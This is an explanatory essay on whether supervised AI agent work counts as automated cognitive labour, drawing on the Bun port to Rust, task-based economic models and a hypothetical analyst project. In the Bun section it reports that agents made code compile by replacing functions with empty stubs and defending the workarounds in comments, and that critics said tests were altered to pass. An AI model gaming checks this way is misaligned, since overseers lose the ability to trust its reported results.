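# What counts as automating cognitive labour when AI systems carry out long tasks under human supervision

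## What the dispute is about

AI agents use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person prompting each one. Some now do work that would take a skilled person days or longer, while a human sets the goal, steps in when the work goes wrong and checks the result. People disagree on whether such work counts as automated. Much of the disagreement is about whether the human's directing and checking are also cognitive labour, meaning mental work, such as planning, writing, analysing or judging, that produces something of value.

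### The Bun port

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, moved the program Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. It contained 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in managing it kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers with full knowledge of the code would have needed about a year. He is well informed but not neutral, and he discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used one of its models before release.

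He ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In a typical workflow, which ran as a loop, one instance of the Claude model wrote a piece of code, two others saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. Up to 64 instances worked at once. They translated 1,448 files, then cleared about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, then fixed failures until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an account in Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, reports that the agents worked through the compiler errors from midnight to 11:30 in the morning, partly while the team slept. The computing came to around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

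Sumner chose the overall approach, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and tried the method on three files before applying it to the rest. For most of the 11 days, he read what the workflows produced. When he found a fault, he generally changed the instructions that had caused it and let the agents repair the code. At the end, he checked the tests, tried the program on his own machine and merged the new code into the main version.

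Measured in working days, the port was almost entirely automated, since Sumner put in 11 days and three engineers working for a year would put in roughly 700. But those 11 days included a good deal of expert work. The developer Willison (2026) called the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which is praise for the engineer at least as much as for the model. Gergely adds that repeating it requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a test suite so thorough that a pass means the program works. Bun already had its test suite when the port began, so the 11 days don't include the labour of building it.

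They also leave out what came after. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, put "completed" in scare quotes because the team had still not released the Rust version by 27 July. That complaint is now out of date. Claude Code had already been running on the Rust code since 17 June, and a stable release for everyone followed on 20 August, in a post that Sumner's team signed with first names, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), *Bun 1.4*. Even so, the release came 14 weeks after the merge. It took eleven days to reach a version that passed the tests, and anyone who counts the labour in the project has to decide whether the project ended there.

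### How economists define automation

Economists who study automation mostly look at tasks, which are units of work that have their own result and that a firm can give to a person or a machine. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) traces the shift from occupations to tasks back to work by Autor, Levy and Murnane in 2003. Looking at tasks is useful because a machine seldom takes over everything an accountant does, but it may take over adding up columns.

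In the simplest version of the model, each task has a production function of its own. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, writes one with three skill groups; with a single kind of labour it reduces to

y(i) = A_L · α_L(i) · l(i) + A_K · α_K(i) · k(i)

Here y(i) is the output of task i, l(i) and k(i) are the labour and capital the firm uses for it, the two α terms measure how good labour and capital are at this task, and the two A terms measure how productive each is in general. Because the terms add up, capital can completely replace labour, and a firm that wants to keep costs down gives the task to whichever does it more cheaply. A task is automated when the firm switches it from labour to capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe automation as capital replacing labour in tasks that labour used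 to perform.

A technology can also raise A_L, which makes workers more productive in all their tasks without replacing them in any. In an earlier paper, *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argue that this is a poor way to represent automation, because in practice machines take over particular tasks, and the two processes have different consequences. In their framework, automating tasks always lowers labour's share of income and can also lower wages. The framework's predictions about supervised AI work therefore depend on which of the two processes it is classified as.

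The Bun port fits this scheme awkwardly because the theory does not specify how large a task is, and much of the answer depends on that choice. If the task is "translate this file", capital replaced labour 1,448 times and the definition applies cleanly. If the task is "port Bun to Rust", capital and labour both worked on it throughout, and nothing suggests that a few more Claude instances could have replaced Sumner, as the additive formula would require. The port also fits awkwardly because Sumner says his team would never have attempted it without AI, so the agents did work that no engineer was doing or was going to do.

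### Augmentation, and tasks that disappear

Augmentation usually means that a machine makes a person more productive at a task the person still performs. The line between augmentation and automation was fairly clear with older tools, since someone using a spreadsheet is still doing the analysis. It is less clear when an AI agent does the analysis and hands it to a person for approval.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses human review to distinguish automation from augmentation. It splits production into steps smaller than a task. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if the AI carries it out and a person reviews and approves the output, and automated if the AI carries it out and passes the output straight to another AI step. In the paper's example, a data scientist asks an AI for a draft report. The AI fetches the data, runs the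 analysis and writes the draft, and the data scientist reviews only the draft. Fetching and analysis are automated, and drafting is augmented. The paper calls the three steps together an AI chain.

The reliability of an AI's steps affects where a firm will want people to check its work. Suppose that prompting for a result and checking it takes t hours, and that the three steps in a chain succeed independently with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. A person who checks only the final result, and restarts the chain after each failure, spends t / (q₁ × q₂ × q₃) hours on average. If t is one hour and each step succeeds 95% of the time, this takes about 1 hour 10 minutes of human time, while checking every step separately takes about 3 hours 10 minutes. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking only the final result takes 8 hours and checking every step takes 6. More reliable AI therefore leads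 firms to check fewer steps, and each step they stop checking moves from augmented to automated, even though the AI is doing the same kind of work in it as before.

Under these definitions, no firm can automate a whole project, because the last step of every chain counts as augmented. This follows from how Demirer and colleagues set up their model and is not evidence about what AI can do. Other researchers could draw the line elsewhere and get very different figures from the same behaviour. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) sorts 3,364 patterns of use from the Anthropic Economic Index, a data set on how people use Claude, into 21.3% automation and 78.7% augmentation. The augmentation share includes "feedback loops" (32.5% of the total), in which a person goes back and forth with the AI to refine its output. Someone who thinks automation can include a few rounds of re-prompting would count these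 as automation, raising its share to 53.8%.

Autor instead distinguishes automation from collaboration by what happens to the expertise in a job. In his slides, automation removes the expertise but may leave labour, as ride-hailing did for drivers. Collaboration removes the supporting tasks and leaves the expertise, as in accounting. By that standard, the Bun port looks like collaboration, because the work left to Sumner was the part that required the most knowledge of Bun.

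Technology can also make a task unnecessary, which is different from having a machine do it. If a web form offers a list of countries, neither a clerk nor a machine has to correct misspelt country names. The move to Rust had a similar effect. In Zig, a programmer must remember to write the clean-up code at each place that needs it. In Rust, the programmer can define it once for a type of object, and it then runs whenever such an object goes out of use, so there is less to remember. Demirer and colleagues exclude such cases by holding the set of steps fixed. These cases matter here because a fall in human hours does not by itself prove that an agent took over the work.

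### The five parts of supervision

Human supervision of an agent's work includes specifying, monitoring, correcting, verifying and accepting it. It helps to separate these activities because they differ a good deal in the skill and time they take. Sumner's post has an example of each.

Specifying means deciding what the agent should produce and which rules it should follow. Sumner decided to translate everything at once, because going piece by piece would have required temporary code to join the two halves. He also decided to keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible so that his team would still recognise it. His three-hour conversation with Claude became a written guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, which was 600 lines long according to Gergely.

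Monitoring means following the work while it runs. It took most of Sumner's 11 days, and it is the part most easily left out of a summary such as "the agents did it in 11 days."

Monitoring may lead to correcting, or intervention, which means human input after the agent has started and before anyone has accepted its work. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared one copy of the code began to shelve and discard each other's changes, and Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, agents assigned to make the code compile did so by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, and they wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later both habits had stopped. These interventions required very little typing, but it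 took judgement to see that something was wrong and what rule would fix it.

Verifying means establishing that finished work is correct and is what the person who asked for it wanted. Sumner made sure that the tests had really run, read a lot of the Zig and Rust side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. He did not read all of the million or so new lines. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026) that Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to this. He asked why, if the tests were good enough to justify trusting code that no human had reviewed, they had not caught the bugs in the old version. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a further complaint, that the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement that the team skipped or deleted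 no tests does not fully answer that complaint. Kelley also has a point about the limits of the tests, because the merged code had passed all of them and by July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. That is a small number for a program of this size, but some of the verifying took place after the merge.

Accepting work means deciding to treat it as done and to take responsibility for it. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, and writes that by then he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not to release it. The release, which did not come until August, was a second and more demanding form of acceptance.

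None of the five has to stay with a human permanently. In the Bun port, agents already did most of the line-by-line reviewing. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical post by Piirainen, a long-time user, quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes to Bun now come from "Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier they came from people prompting Claude.

### A 40-hour project

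The Bun port is a poor case for exact accounting because Sumner gives no count of his hours and nobody did the same job by hand. An invented example avoids both problems. An analyst at a mail-order firm would need 40 hours to find out why customers leave, which includes collecting and cleaning the sales records, testing several explanations and writing a report. The firm instead gives the project to an agent, which works for 30 hours. The analyst spends 4 hours on it, with 1 hour to specify the question and the form of the report, 1 hour to re-prompt the agent after it goes off course, and 2 hours to check the result before she accepts it. Nobody watches the agent in between, and the report is as good as the one she would have written alone.

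Human time on the project has fallen by 90%, from 40 hours to 4, and the dispute is over how to classify the remaining 4 hours. There are four main views. The first is that specifying, re-prompting and checking are cognitive labour the project cannot do without, so the agent has automated only part of the project. The second is that the agent has automated the whole 40-hour task, and the analyst's 4 hours belong to a new task, supervising, that did not exist before. The third is that automation is a matter of degree, so it is more useful to tell the firm how much human work remains, and of what kind, than to answer yes or no. On the fourth view, which uses a test Autor puts to workers in general, "Would we be missed?", the project is automated only if the firm could remove the analyst and still get about as much usable work.

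## The view that supervision is cognitive labour, so the task is only partly automated

In the 40-hour example, the firm pays the analyst for her 4 hours of supervision. Editors, auditors and building inspectors are paid mainly to judge what other people have made, and this is generally accepted as work. If checking a set of accounts is cognitive labour when a person wrote them, it seems to be cognitive labour when an agent wrote them too.

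Checking an agent's work also takes skill. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants using the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries in between, missed small errors that mattered. A new display cut the time participants spent finding errors. Their criteria for a correct answer were also subjective and changed, so the person checking was partly deciding what the answer should be.

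Supervision can also change the result. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes a study of 2,133 medical cases in which doctors who reviewed AI suggestions before giving a diagnosis were right in 15 to 20% more cases than the AI alone. But supervision doesn't always improve the result. In another study the paper describes, radiologists used the diagnostic tool CheXpert, which on its own beat two-thirds of radiologists. They often overruled it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure, and on average they did no better with it than without it. Bad supervision is still labour, but it gives a firm less reason to think the work needs supervision.

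Watching fewer of an agent's steps may only shift the labour to before and after the task. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), someone still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do and which actions need permission, then validate the result and repair any side effects afterwards. The paper does not measure hours, so it does not show how much labour, if any, is saved.

### Why checking becomes the scarce input

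Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around the labour of checking. Each task i has two costs. The first is the cost of having a machine do it:

c_A(i) = H(i) / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H(i) measures how complex the task is, K_C is computing power, and A and K_IP are the public and private knowledge that a machine can draw on. The second is the cost of verifying the result:

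c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t(i) is the time until the truth about the result is known, and S is the checker's experience. Automating a task saves money when c_A is lower than the human wage for it. The firm can afford to verify the output when c_H is below a budget B, which reflects what the task is worth and what the firm would pay for safety.

Tasks that meet both conditions fall in what Catalini and colleagues call the safe industrial zone. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in the runaway risk zone, where firms are tempted to use the output unchecked. Tasks that are too expensive to automate fall in the human artisan zone if people can affordably verify the results, and in the pure tacit zone if they can't.

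More computing power lowers c_A for every task, but it does not appear in the formula for c_H. Checking also uses human time, and there is a fixed amount of that. Someone who can judge one agent's output perfectly well may not have the hours to judge a hundred agents' output. In the model, the economy's effective labour is

L_E = (S × T)^(1−α) × L_m^α

where T is the time people spend steering and verifying. L_m is measurable work, which people can do themselves or leave to agents whose output someone can verify. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative weight of the two. Suppose α is one half and nobody has any more time for supervision. Four times as much measurable work then gives only twice as much effective labour. With no supervision at all, effective labour is zero however many agents there are.

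This equation expresses the claim that supervision is labour but doesn't prove it. Catalini and colleagues chose the equation because it is easy to work with, and any equation of this form makes supervision indispensable. Also, t(i) is longer than the time someone spends checking. It includes the wait before an error would show, because somebody bears the risk in the meantime. The analyst may read the agent's report in 2 hours, but the firm may need a year to learn whether the report was right about why customers leave. Much of the cost of verification in the model is therefore the cost of bearing risk, so a high c_H does not by itself mean that much human work remains.

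The boundary between the human and machine parts also moves. Catalini and colleagues count checking as a separate human input only until someone can reduce it to a measurement. Once a test can show whether the output is right, they reclassify the checking as execution, which a machine can take over. Bun's test suite turned the checking of a large part of the port into execution. Experts speed up this process because each time they correct an agent or score its work, they leave a record that developers can use to train the next one. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. If they are right, the analyst's successor may not need the hour she spent re-prompting, so a statement that the project is partly automated should include a date.

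### Carrying out work and judging it

As agents do more of the execution, the work left to people is mostly judgement. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that in software, human judgement is becoming scarcer than the effort of writing code, and that people have to supply it whenever a decision needs their authority or depends on missing context.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) defines judgement more exactly. It separates judgement from implementation, which is the work of carrying out an improvement and depends on the worker's skill and effort. It also divides judgement into two kinds. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice something to start or improve. Payoff judgement is the ability to know which action to take in a given situation, or to recognise a good result and make use of it. Design software can do a product designer's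 calculations, but she has to see what could be better about the product. An AI can help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but the doctor still has to know which treatment it calls for. Writing takes both kinds, since an author has to find something worth saying and then tell whether the draft says it.

In their model, a worker improves a task in rounds. In each round she spots an opportunity with probability γ, and the work ends the first time she doesn't. If each opportunity brings a net benefit M, and a later benefit counts as much as an early one, the whole process is worth

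V = γ × M / (1 − γ)

This comes to 4M for a worker with γ = 0.8 and 9M for a worker with γ = 0.9, so a tool that raises M by a given amount is worth more than twice as much to the second worker. Better tools replace skill and effort in implementation and make opportunity judgement more valuable. They usually make payoff judgement more valuable too, unless people with the tool reduce their effort so much that the work succeeds less often.

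In the 40-hour example, the agent does nearly all of the implementation. The analyst uses opportunity judgement when she frames the question and when she sees that the agent has gone off course, and payoff judgement when she decides whether the report is good enough to act on. The model supports the idea that counting her 4 hours understates their value. But it doesn't quite show that judgement is labour, because it treats only implementation as taking effort and both kinds of judgement as abilities a person simply has. The claim that judging takes up scarce hours comes from Catalini and colleagues.

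Agrawal and colleagues also explain why they expect people to keep making the judgements. Full automation requires someone to specify the judgement in advance, which they assume always loses some flexibility. Suppose the worker's γ is 0.8 and an automated system keeps 90% of that, giving it a γ of 0.72. The multiple of M then drops from 4 to about 2.6, because each missed opportunity also ends the chance of later ones. The system would have to gain about 56% more from each opportunity to match the worker. Since better tools also raise what the worker achieves, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that progress in tools may make full automation less attractive.

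That conclusion holds only if better tools don't restore the lost flexibility. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents are acquiring both kinds of judgement, and that the need to verify work will still limit what firms can hand over after judgement no longer does. A person may recognise good work without being able to write down what makes it good, so she has to look at each piece herself. They seem to have the stronger argument about whether agents are acquiring judgement, at least for work with quick feedback. An agent that changes its approach when a test fails is already doing something nobody specified in advance.

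### The hard parts stay, and the skill fades

Long before AI agents, engineers had found that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to eliminate him, but leave him the tasks they don't know how to automate. He has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, which is when the plant is behaving unusually and he needs more skill than average.

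An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. An operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may lose this skill. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

Monitoring is no easier, because even motivated people can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is odd to ask the operator to check them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on operator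 training.

Autor and Manyika give the example of Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off and returned control to the pilots. They had little recent practice in flying by hand and faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages. The aircraft could still fly, but they put it into a stall and did not recover.

Only some of this applies to an analyst checking a report. Bainbridge was writing about processes that someone has to control within seconds or minutes, and she observes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time. The analyst can take the afternoon. But the loss of skill does apply to her. She can check the report in 2 hours partly because she has done such investigations by hand, and supervising may not maintain that ability.

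The people who succeed today's supervisors may never gain the experience needed to check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with hours of hands-on work and practice, and fades at a constant rate. If those hours fall by half, experience eventually falls by half too, and checking costs twice as much at the same wage. They cite falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI as evidence. That fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

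### An expert and a novice with the same agent

If supervision matters because of the expertise it needs, Autor's distinction between automation and collaboration can serve as the test. Autor and Manyika apply it to tools. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, work without oversight, while collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chain saws, help only people who bring expertise of their own. Autor and Manyika write that if a tool still needs the user's expertise as a fail-safe, automation "is failing to deliver on its promise".

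Suppose the mail-order firm gives the agent's draft report to two people. The draft counts every closed account as a lost customer, even when the customer opened another. The analyst suspects the number of losses is too high, investigates, and has the agent correct the analysis. A new employee who has never worked with customer data finds the report clear and accepts it after ten minutes.

If the firm measured only human time, the new employee's project would seem the more automated of the two. By the expertise test, neither is automated, because the report is correct only if the supervisor knows the subject. The new employee has used a collaboration tool as if it were an automation tool. Autor and Manyika think this is common, with experts using chatbots to try out ideas and novices treating them as oracles. A novice can't easily compensate by checking every statement, since that may take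 as much time as the tool saved.

Catalini and colleagues express the same difference by multiplying each hour of supervision by the supervisor's experience, so an expert's hour counts for more. An expert's hour also costs more, and if wages rise faster than experience does, an expert's check is more expensive than a novice's even though it is quicker. Firms will then be tempted to do without it.

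The expertise test is more lenient than the view that all supervision counts. Suppose a later version of the agent stops making such mistakes, and over many projects the new employee's reports are as good as the analyst's. Under this test, the work is then automated, even if somebody still reads every report before it goes out.

### Every machine has a user

An obvious objection is that the view sets too strict a standard for automation. Someone has to load a dishwasher, choose the programme and check the plates afterwards, and someone has to tell a lift which floor to go to. If specifying and checking are always labour, and any labour makes a task only partly automated, then nothing has ever been fully automated. AI researchers have been asked in some surveys when machines will do a task unaided, but few people would apply that standard to dishwashers. Autor and Manyika themselves call lifts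 and transmissions automated.

The best reply is to count supervision as cognitive labour only when it takes significant time, requires skill in the work itself, and affects the result. A lift passenger spends seconds on the controls, needs no training, and only says where she wants to go, as she would have had to with a human operator. Other cases are less clear.

| Case | Human time | Skill in the work | Effect on the result |
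|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in an automatic lift | Seconds | None | Sets the destination |
| Pilot monitoring an autopilot | Most of the flight | Years of training | Usually none, occasionally decisive |
| Reviewer who approves code unread | Minutes | Unused | None |
| Analyst in the 40-hour project | 4 hours | Enough to do the analysis by hand | Puts the agent back on course and may correct the report |

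Time is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative. Sumner's rule about workarounds took moments to give but changed how dozens of agents worked. The reviewer in the table could spend all day approving code without improving any of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about reports of agents producing large amounts of code for people to approve. The amount of code doesn't show how closely anyone reviewed it or whether the approval step changed any verdict.

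The effect of supervision on the result is harder to establish, and one project is not enough to show it. A check that finds nothing may still be worth paying for, just as a pilot is useful on flights where nothing goes wrong. The effect depends on how often checking changes the outcome over many projects and how bad the errors would have been, both of which have to be measured. The limits are a matter of choice, because the idea of labour doesn't determine whether supervision becomes negligible at 5% of the original hours or at 1%.

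The analyst's project exceeds any reasonable limit. Her 4 hours are 10% of the time the work would have taken by hand, and they require someone who could have done it by hand. Part of her first hour probably shouldn't count, since anyone who commissions a report has to say what it should cover, whoever writes it. That still leaves the hour of re-prompting and the 2 hours of checking. Calling the project 90% automated based on hours alone would be misleading, because most of the agent's work might have been useless without the hour she spent redirecting it.

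The answer would change if, over fifty such projects, her corrections and checks never altered a report and a colleague from another department got equally good results. She would then be doing little more than the lift passenger, apart from choosing the question. As long as the firm needs an analyst to supervise the agent, it is still paying for analysis, though for much less of it than before.

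## The view that the task is automated and supervising it is a new task

People who think the agent in the 40-hour example has automated the whole project see the analyst as being like an architect's client. A couple who want a new house write a brief giving the number of bedrooms and the budget, reject the architect's first two drafts and accept the third. This may take them several evenings of hard thought, but nobody would say that they had done the architecture, or even a tenth of it. On this view, the analyst's 4 hours are labour, but they are a client's labour, and the project used to require an analyst's labour.

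Copyright law treats clients similarly. Someone who commissions a sculpture and makes suggestions is not its author, though someone who sketches the design may be, according to Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI Generated Works*. The US Copyright Office has extended this rule to AI, holding that a person who only describes what a work should look like is not a joint author, whether they give the description to an artist or an AI model (Skadden, *Copyright Office Publishes Report*, 2025). Refining the prompt many times makes no difference, because effort does not count as originality. The Office limits this conclusion to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship*, 2025).

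So a person can work for days on prompts and, in law, have made none of the picture. Copyright is only a partial guide, because it protects expression but not ideas. Expression is most of the work in a picture, but most of the work in investigating why customers leave may be having the right idea, which a prompt can contain.

The architect is also a person, so hiring her automates nothing, and the comparison supports only the claim that the client did not do the work. The rest of the argument is that an agent is a machine, so if automation means transferring a task from human labour to a machine, the task has been automated even when a person briefed the agent and checked the result.

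### How automation removes and creates work

Economists have a framework that can describe supervision in this way. Acemoglu and Restrepo separate three effects of automation on the demand for labour.

The first is displacement, the loss of work when a firm switches a task from people to a cheaper machine. When the mail-order firm gives its investigation to the agent, the analyst loses 40 hours of work.

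The productivity effect comes next. Each investigation now costs less, so the firm may order more investigations, or lower its prices and sell more goods. Either way, it needs more labour for the tasks that people still do, such as packing orders, although the old task does not return to people.

The third effect is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which labour has a comparative advantage over machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks always raise the demand for labour and labour's share of income. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, includes overseeing AI, writing prompts and verifying output among the new tasks that AI creates.

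In this framework, supervising the agent is a new task, and adding it does not make the analysis a human task again. If a second agent later took over the supervision, the firm would have automated one more task, and the analysis would still count as automated.

The framework permits this description but doesn't require it. As with the Bun port, the answer depends on how broadly the task is defined. If the task is "produce a report the firm can rely on", people are still working on it. It is also doubtful that supervision is new. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on agents in industry, predicts that people in coordinating roles will move from coordinating to governing the coordination, by setting objectives, deciding how far to trust the agents, handling unusual cases and auditing decisions. Managers already do all of this for human staff, so supervision may be new to the analyst, but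 it is an existing kind of work that more people will now do.

### The human computers at Langley

Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes the women who did this job at the Langley laboratory of NACA, NASA's predecessor. From 1935 they took over calculations that the engineers had been doing. They read pressure measurements from films of wind-tunnel tests, ran the calculations with slide rules and desk machines, plotted the results, and checked them before returning them to the engineers. A computer could do more in a morning than an engineer alone could do in a day. By 1946 Langley had trained about 400 women for the job.

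In 1947 the laboratory acquired the Bell Electronic Computer, and a group headed by Sara Bullock programmed it on punched tape. Other human computers also began programming. According to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*, Dorothy Vaughan, who managed the section of African-American women, risked losing her job as demand for human computers fell. She moved to the division that worked with electronic computers and became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN.

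Engineers at Langley therefore handed over their calculations twice, first to people and then to machines. They didn't do the calculating either time, but only the handover to machines was automation. The women who wrote the programs didn't do the machine's calculating either, although it could do nothing without them. This fits the view well, as does an episode at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Holland writes that most of the male engineers there distrusted the new machines and left them to the women. The machines' calculations were still automated despite that distrust.

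The case fits less well in two other respects. A program sets out every step of a calculation, so the programmer knows what the machine will do, whereas an agent is given a goal and chooses the steps itself, so someone has to check its choices. A programmer can also use one program for many tests, so her labour per calculation keeps falling, but the analyst's 4 hours cover only one report, and the next will need its own briefing and checking.

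The history also doesn't show that the new work made up for the old, because these accounts don't include figures for how many human computers became programmers and how many left. The change was slow, too. Langley was still hiring human computers in 1967, when Christine Darden joined, and she spent five years doing both computing and programming before she moved into research.

### Whether delegation is automation

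Many programmers would object that handing work to an agent is delegation rather than automation. Thudfactor's *With AI, are we automating?*, a post on a personal blog, makes this case. An automated process runs unattended for long stretches until something breaks. People who are delegated work fill in gaps in their instructions, approach the problem in their own way and return work that may need correction. The post argues that language models behave like people doing delegated work. They often do well while someone guides them and validates the results, but if nobody does, even a 5% failure rate can produce an unmanageable number of errors.

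The failure rate matters because nobody knows in advance which results are wrong. Suppose the agent writes 100 reports and 5 contain a serious error. Someone has to check all 100 to find those 5, which takes 200 hours at 2 hours per report. By contrast, if a program makes the same error every time, someone can correct the program once and use it safely from then on.

But a machine can do the work even if it is unreliable. Engineers called the industrial plants that Bainbridge studied automated, even though operators had to watch them for faults. The analyst can have both delegated the report and automated it, because "delegated" describes her relationship to whatever wrote it and "automated" describes what kind of thing wrote it. The objection does show that "automated" is likely to mislead here, since most people will assume that they can leave an automated process alone.

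Delegating work also takes effort when the worker is human. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the essayist Gwern suggests asking whether you could give the job to a person who worked for free. If explaining the job would take longer than doing it, a cleverer machine given the same short instructions might not help. By this reasoning, we can learn little about the agent from most of the hour the analyst spends on the brief, since she would have spent that time briefing a human contractor too.

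### Stating a want and solving part of the problem

The objection that a prompt can contain the answer is harder to dismiss. Gwern spent an hour or two writing a short essay arguing that cats bite people who pet them because petting sets off their instinct to catch prey. He asked several 2024 language models for feedback and estimates that they contributed less than 5% of the essay's value. But he thinks a model with access to his notes and past writing could have produced the essay from one sentence, "spontaneous biting is prey drive!", and he would pay $100 for that.

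Such a system would eliminate nearly all of his working time, but the one sentence left to him would contain what was new in the essay. It would be odd to call him merely the client, because he would still have done the thinking after handing over the drafting.

The best answer is to look at what the person told the agent. A person who states a want describes what the result should be like or what it is for, and the agent still has to find the solution. The person has solved part of the problem only if the prompt contains something the agent would otherwise have had to work out.

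In the 40-hour example, the analyst might write: "Cover everyone who left in the past two years, and keep it short enough for the directors to read in ten minutes." This prompt gives the agent no information about why customers leave. She might instead write: "Price isn't the reason. The losses began when we changed courier, so compare areas where deliveries got slower with areas where they didn't." This prompt contains an explanation and a way to test it, and the firm would have paid an outside consultant for both.

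The architect's clients can cross the same line. The couple are stating a want when they say the kitchen is too dark, but they do some of the architecture if they work out that moving the staircase would let in the light. Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* (2025) describes similar examples from the Copyright Office. A person who wrote a description of a cat smoking a pipe had no claim to the picture, because the AI filled in details such as the cat's breed and pose. A user who supplied her own sketch kept her copyright in the parts that survived in the output.

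Some prompts are harder to sort. "We changed courier in March" is a fact that perhaps only someone at the firm knows, and clients often give contractors such facts. The prompt becomes part of the solution when the analyst adds what she thinks follows from the fact. When she writes "The number of lost customers looks too high", she points to where the error is but not what it is. If the error takes days to find and minutes to fix, she has done most of that piece of work.

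*MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a system for mathematical research, gives experts both kinds of role. When the agents finish a task, an expert may still have to bring the result up to publishable quality. When the agents get stuck, a mathematician reads a report on the impasse, works out the cause and prescribes a way forward, and the system resumes from where it stopped. Prescribing a way forward is mathematics, even if it takes only a few minutes. Improving a finished proof may be too, if the expert supplies a better line of reasoning. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for people who work with such systems, says that in its most autonomous set-up the human "steers, audits". Auditing fits the idea of a new task fairly well, but whether steering does depends on what the researcher says.

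A dispute from September 2026 shows why the prompts matter. Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the scientists asked for "interesting new examples" of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents searched a database and picked out 3,500 candidates, and one agent noticed an unusual repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of the candidates.

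That request states a goal, and if the agents had no other direction, they did the search and made the discovery themselves. But outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) points out. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, also worries that Anthropic trained later models on his group's findings. The group had studied the same system for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and manuscripts. Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts. If Mestre were right, the agents would still have carried out the search, but the discovery would be much weaker evidence that an agent can supply the central idea.

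### What happens to the demand for analysts

On the strictest reading of this view, the firm in the 40-hour project has automated 40 hours of analysis and created a 4-hour task of supervision. The hour of re-prompting is harder to classify. If the agent had drifted into studying profits and the analyst told it to return to the question of why customers leave, she was only repeating what she wanted. But if she sent the prompt about the courier, she did some of the old analysis herself, so the agent automated most of it rather than all of it.

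Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, use a stricter definition, under which an agentic system must, among other things, deliver finished work with no human intervention at intermediate steps. The analyst's agent fails this condition regardless of what she wrote during the hour of re-prompting. The condition is easier to apply because it requires only a record of when she intervened, but it doesn't distinguish between giving the agent a reminder and giving it a solution.

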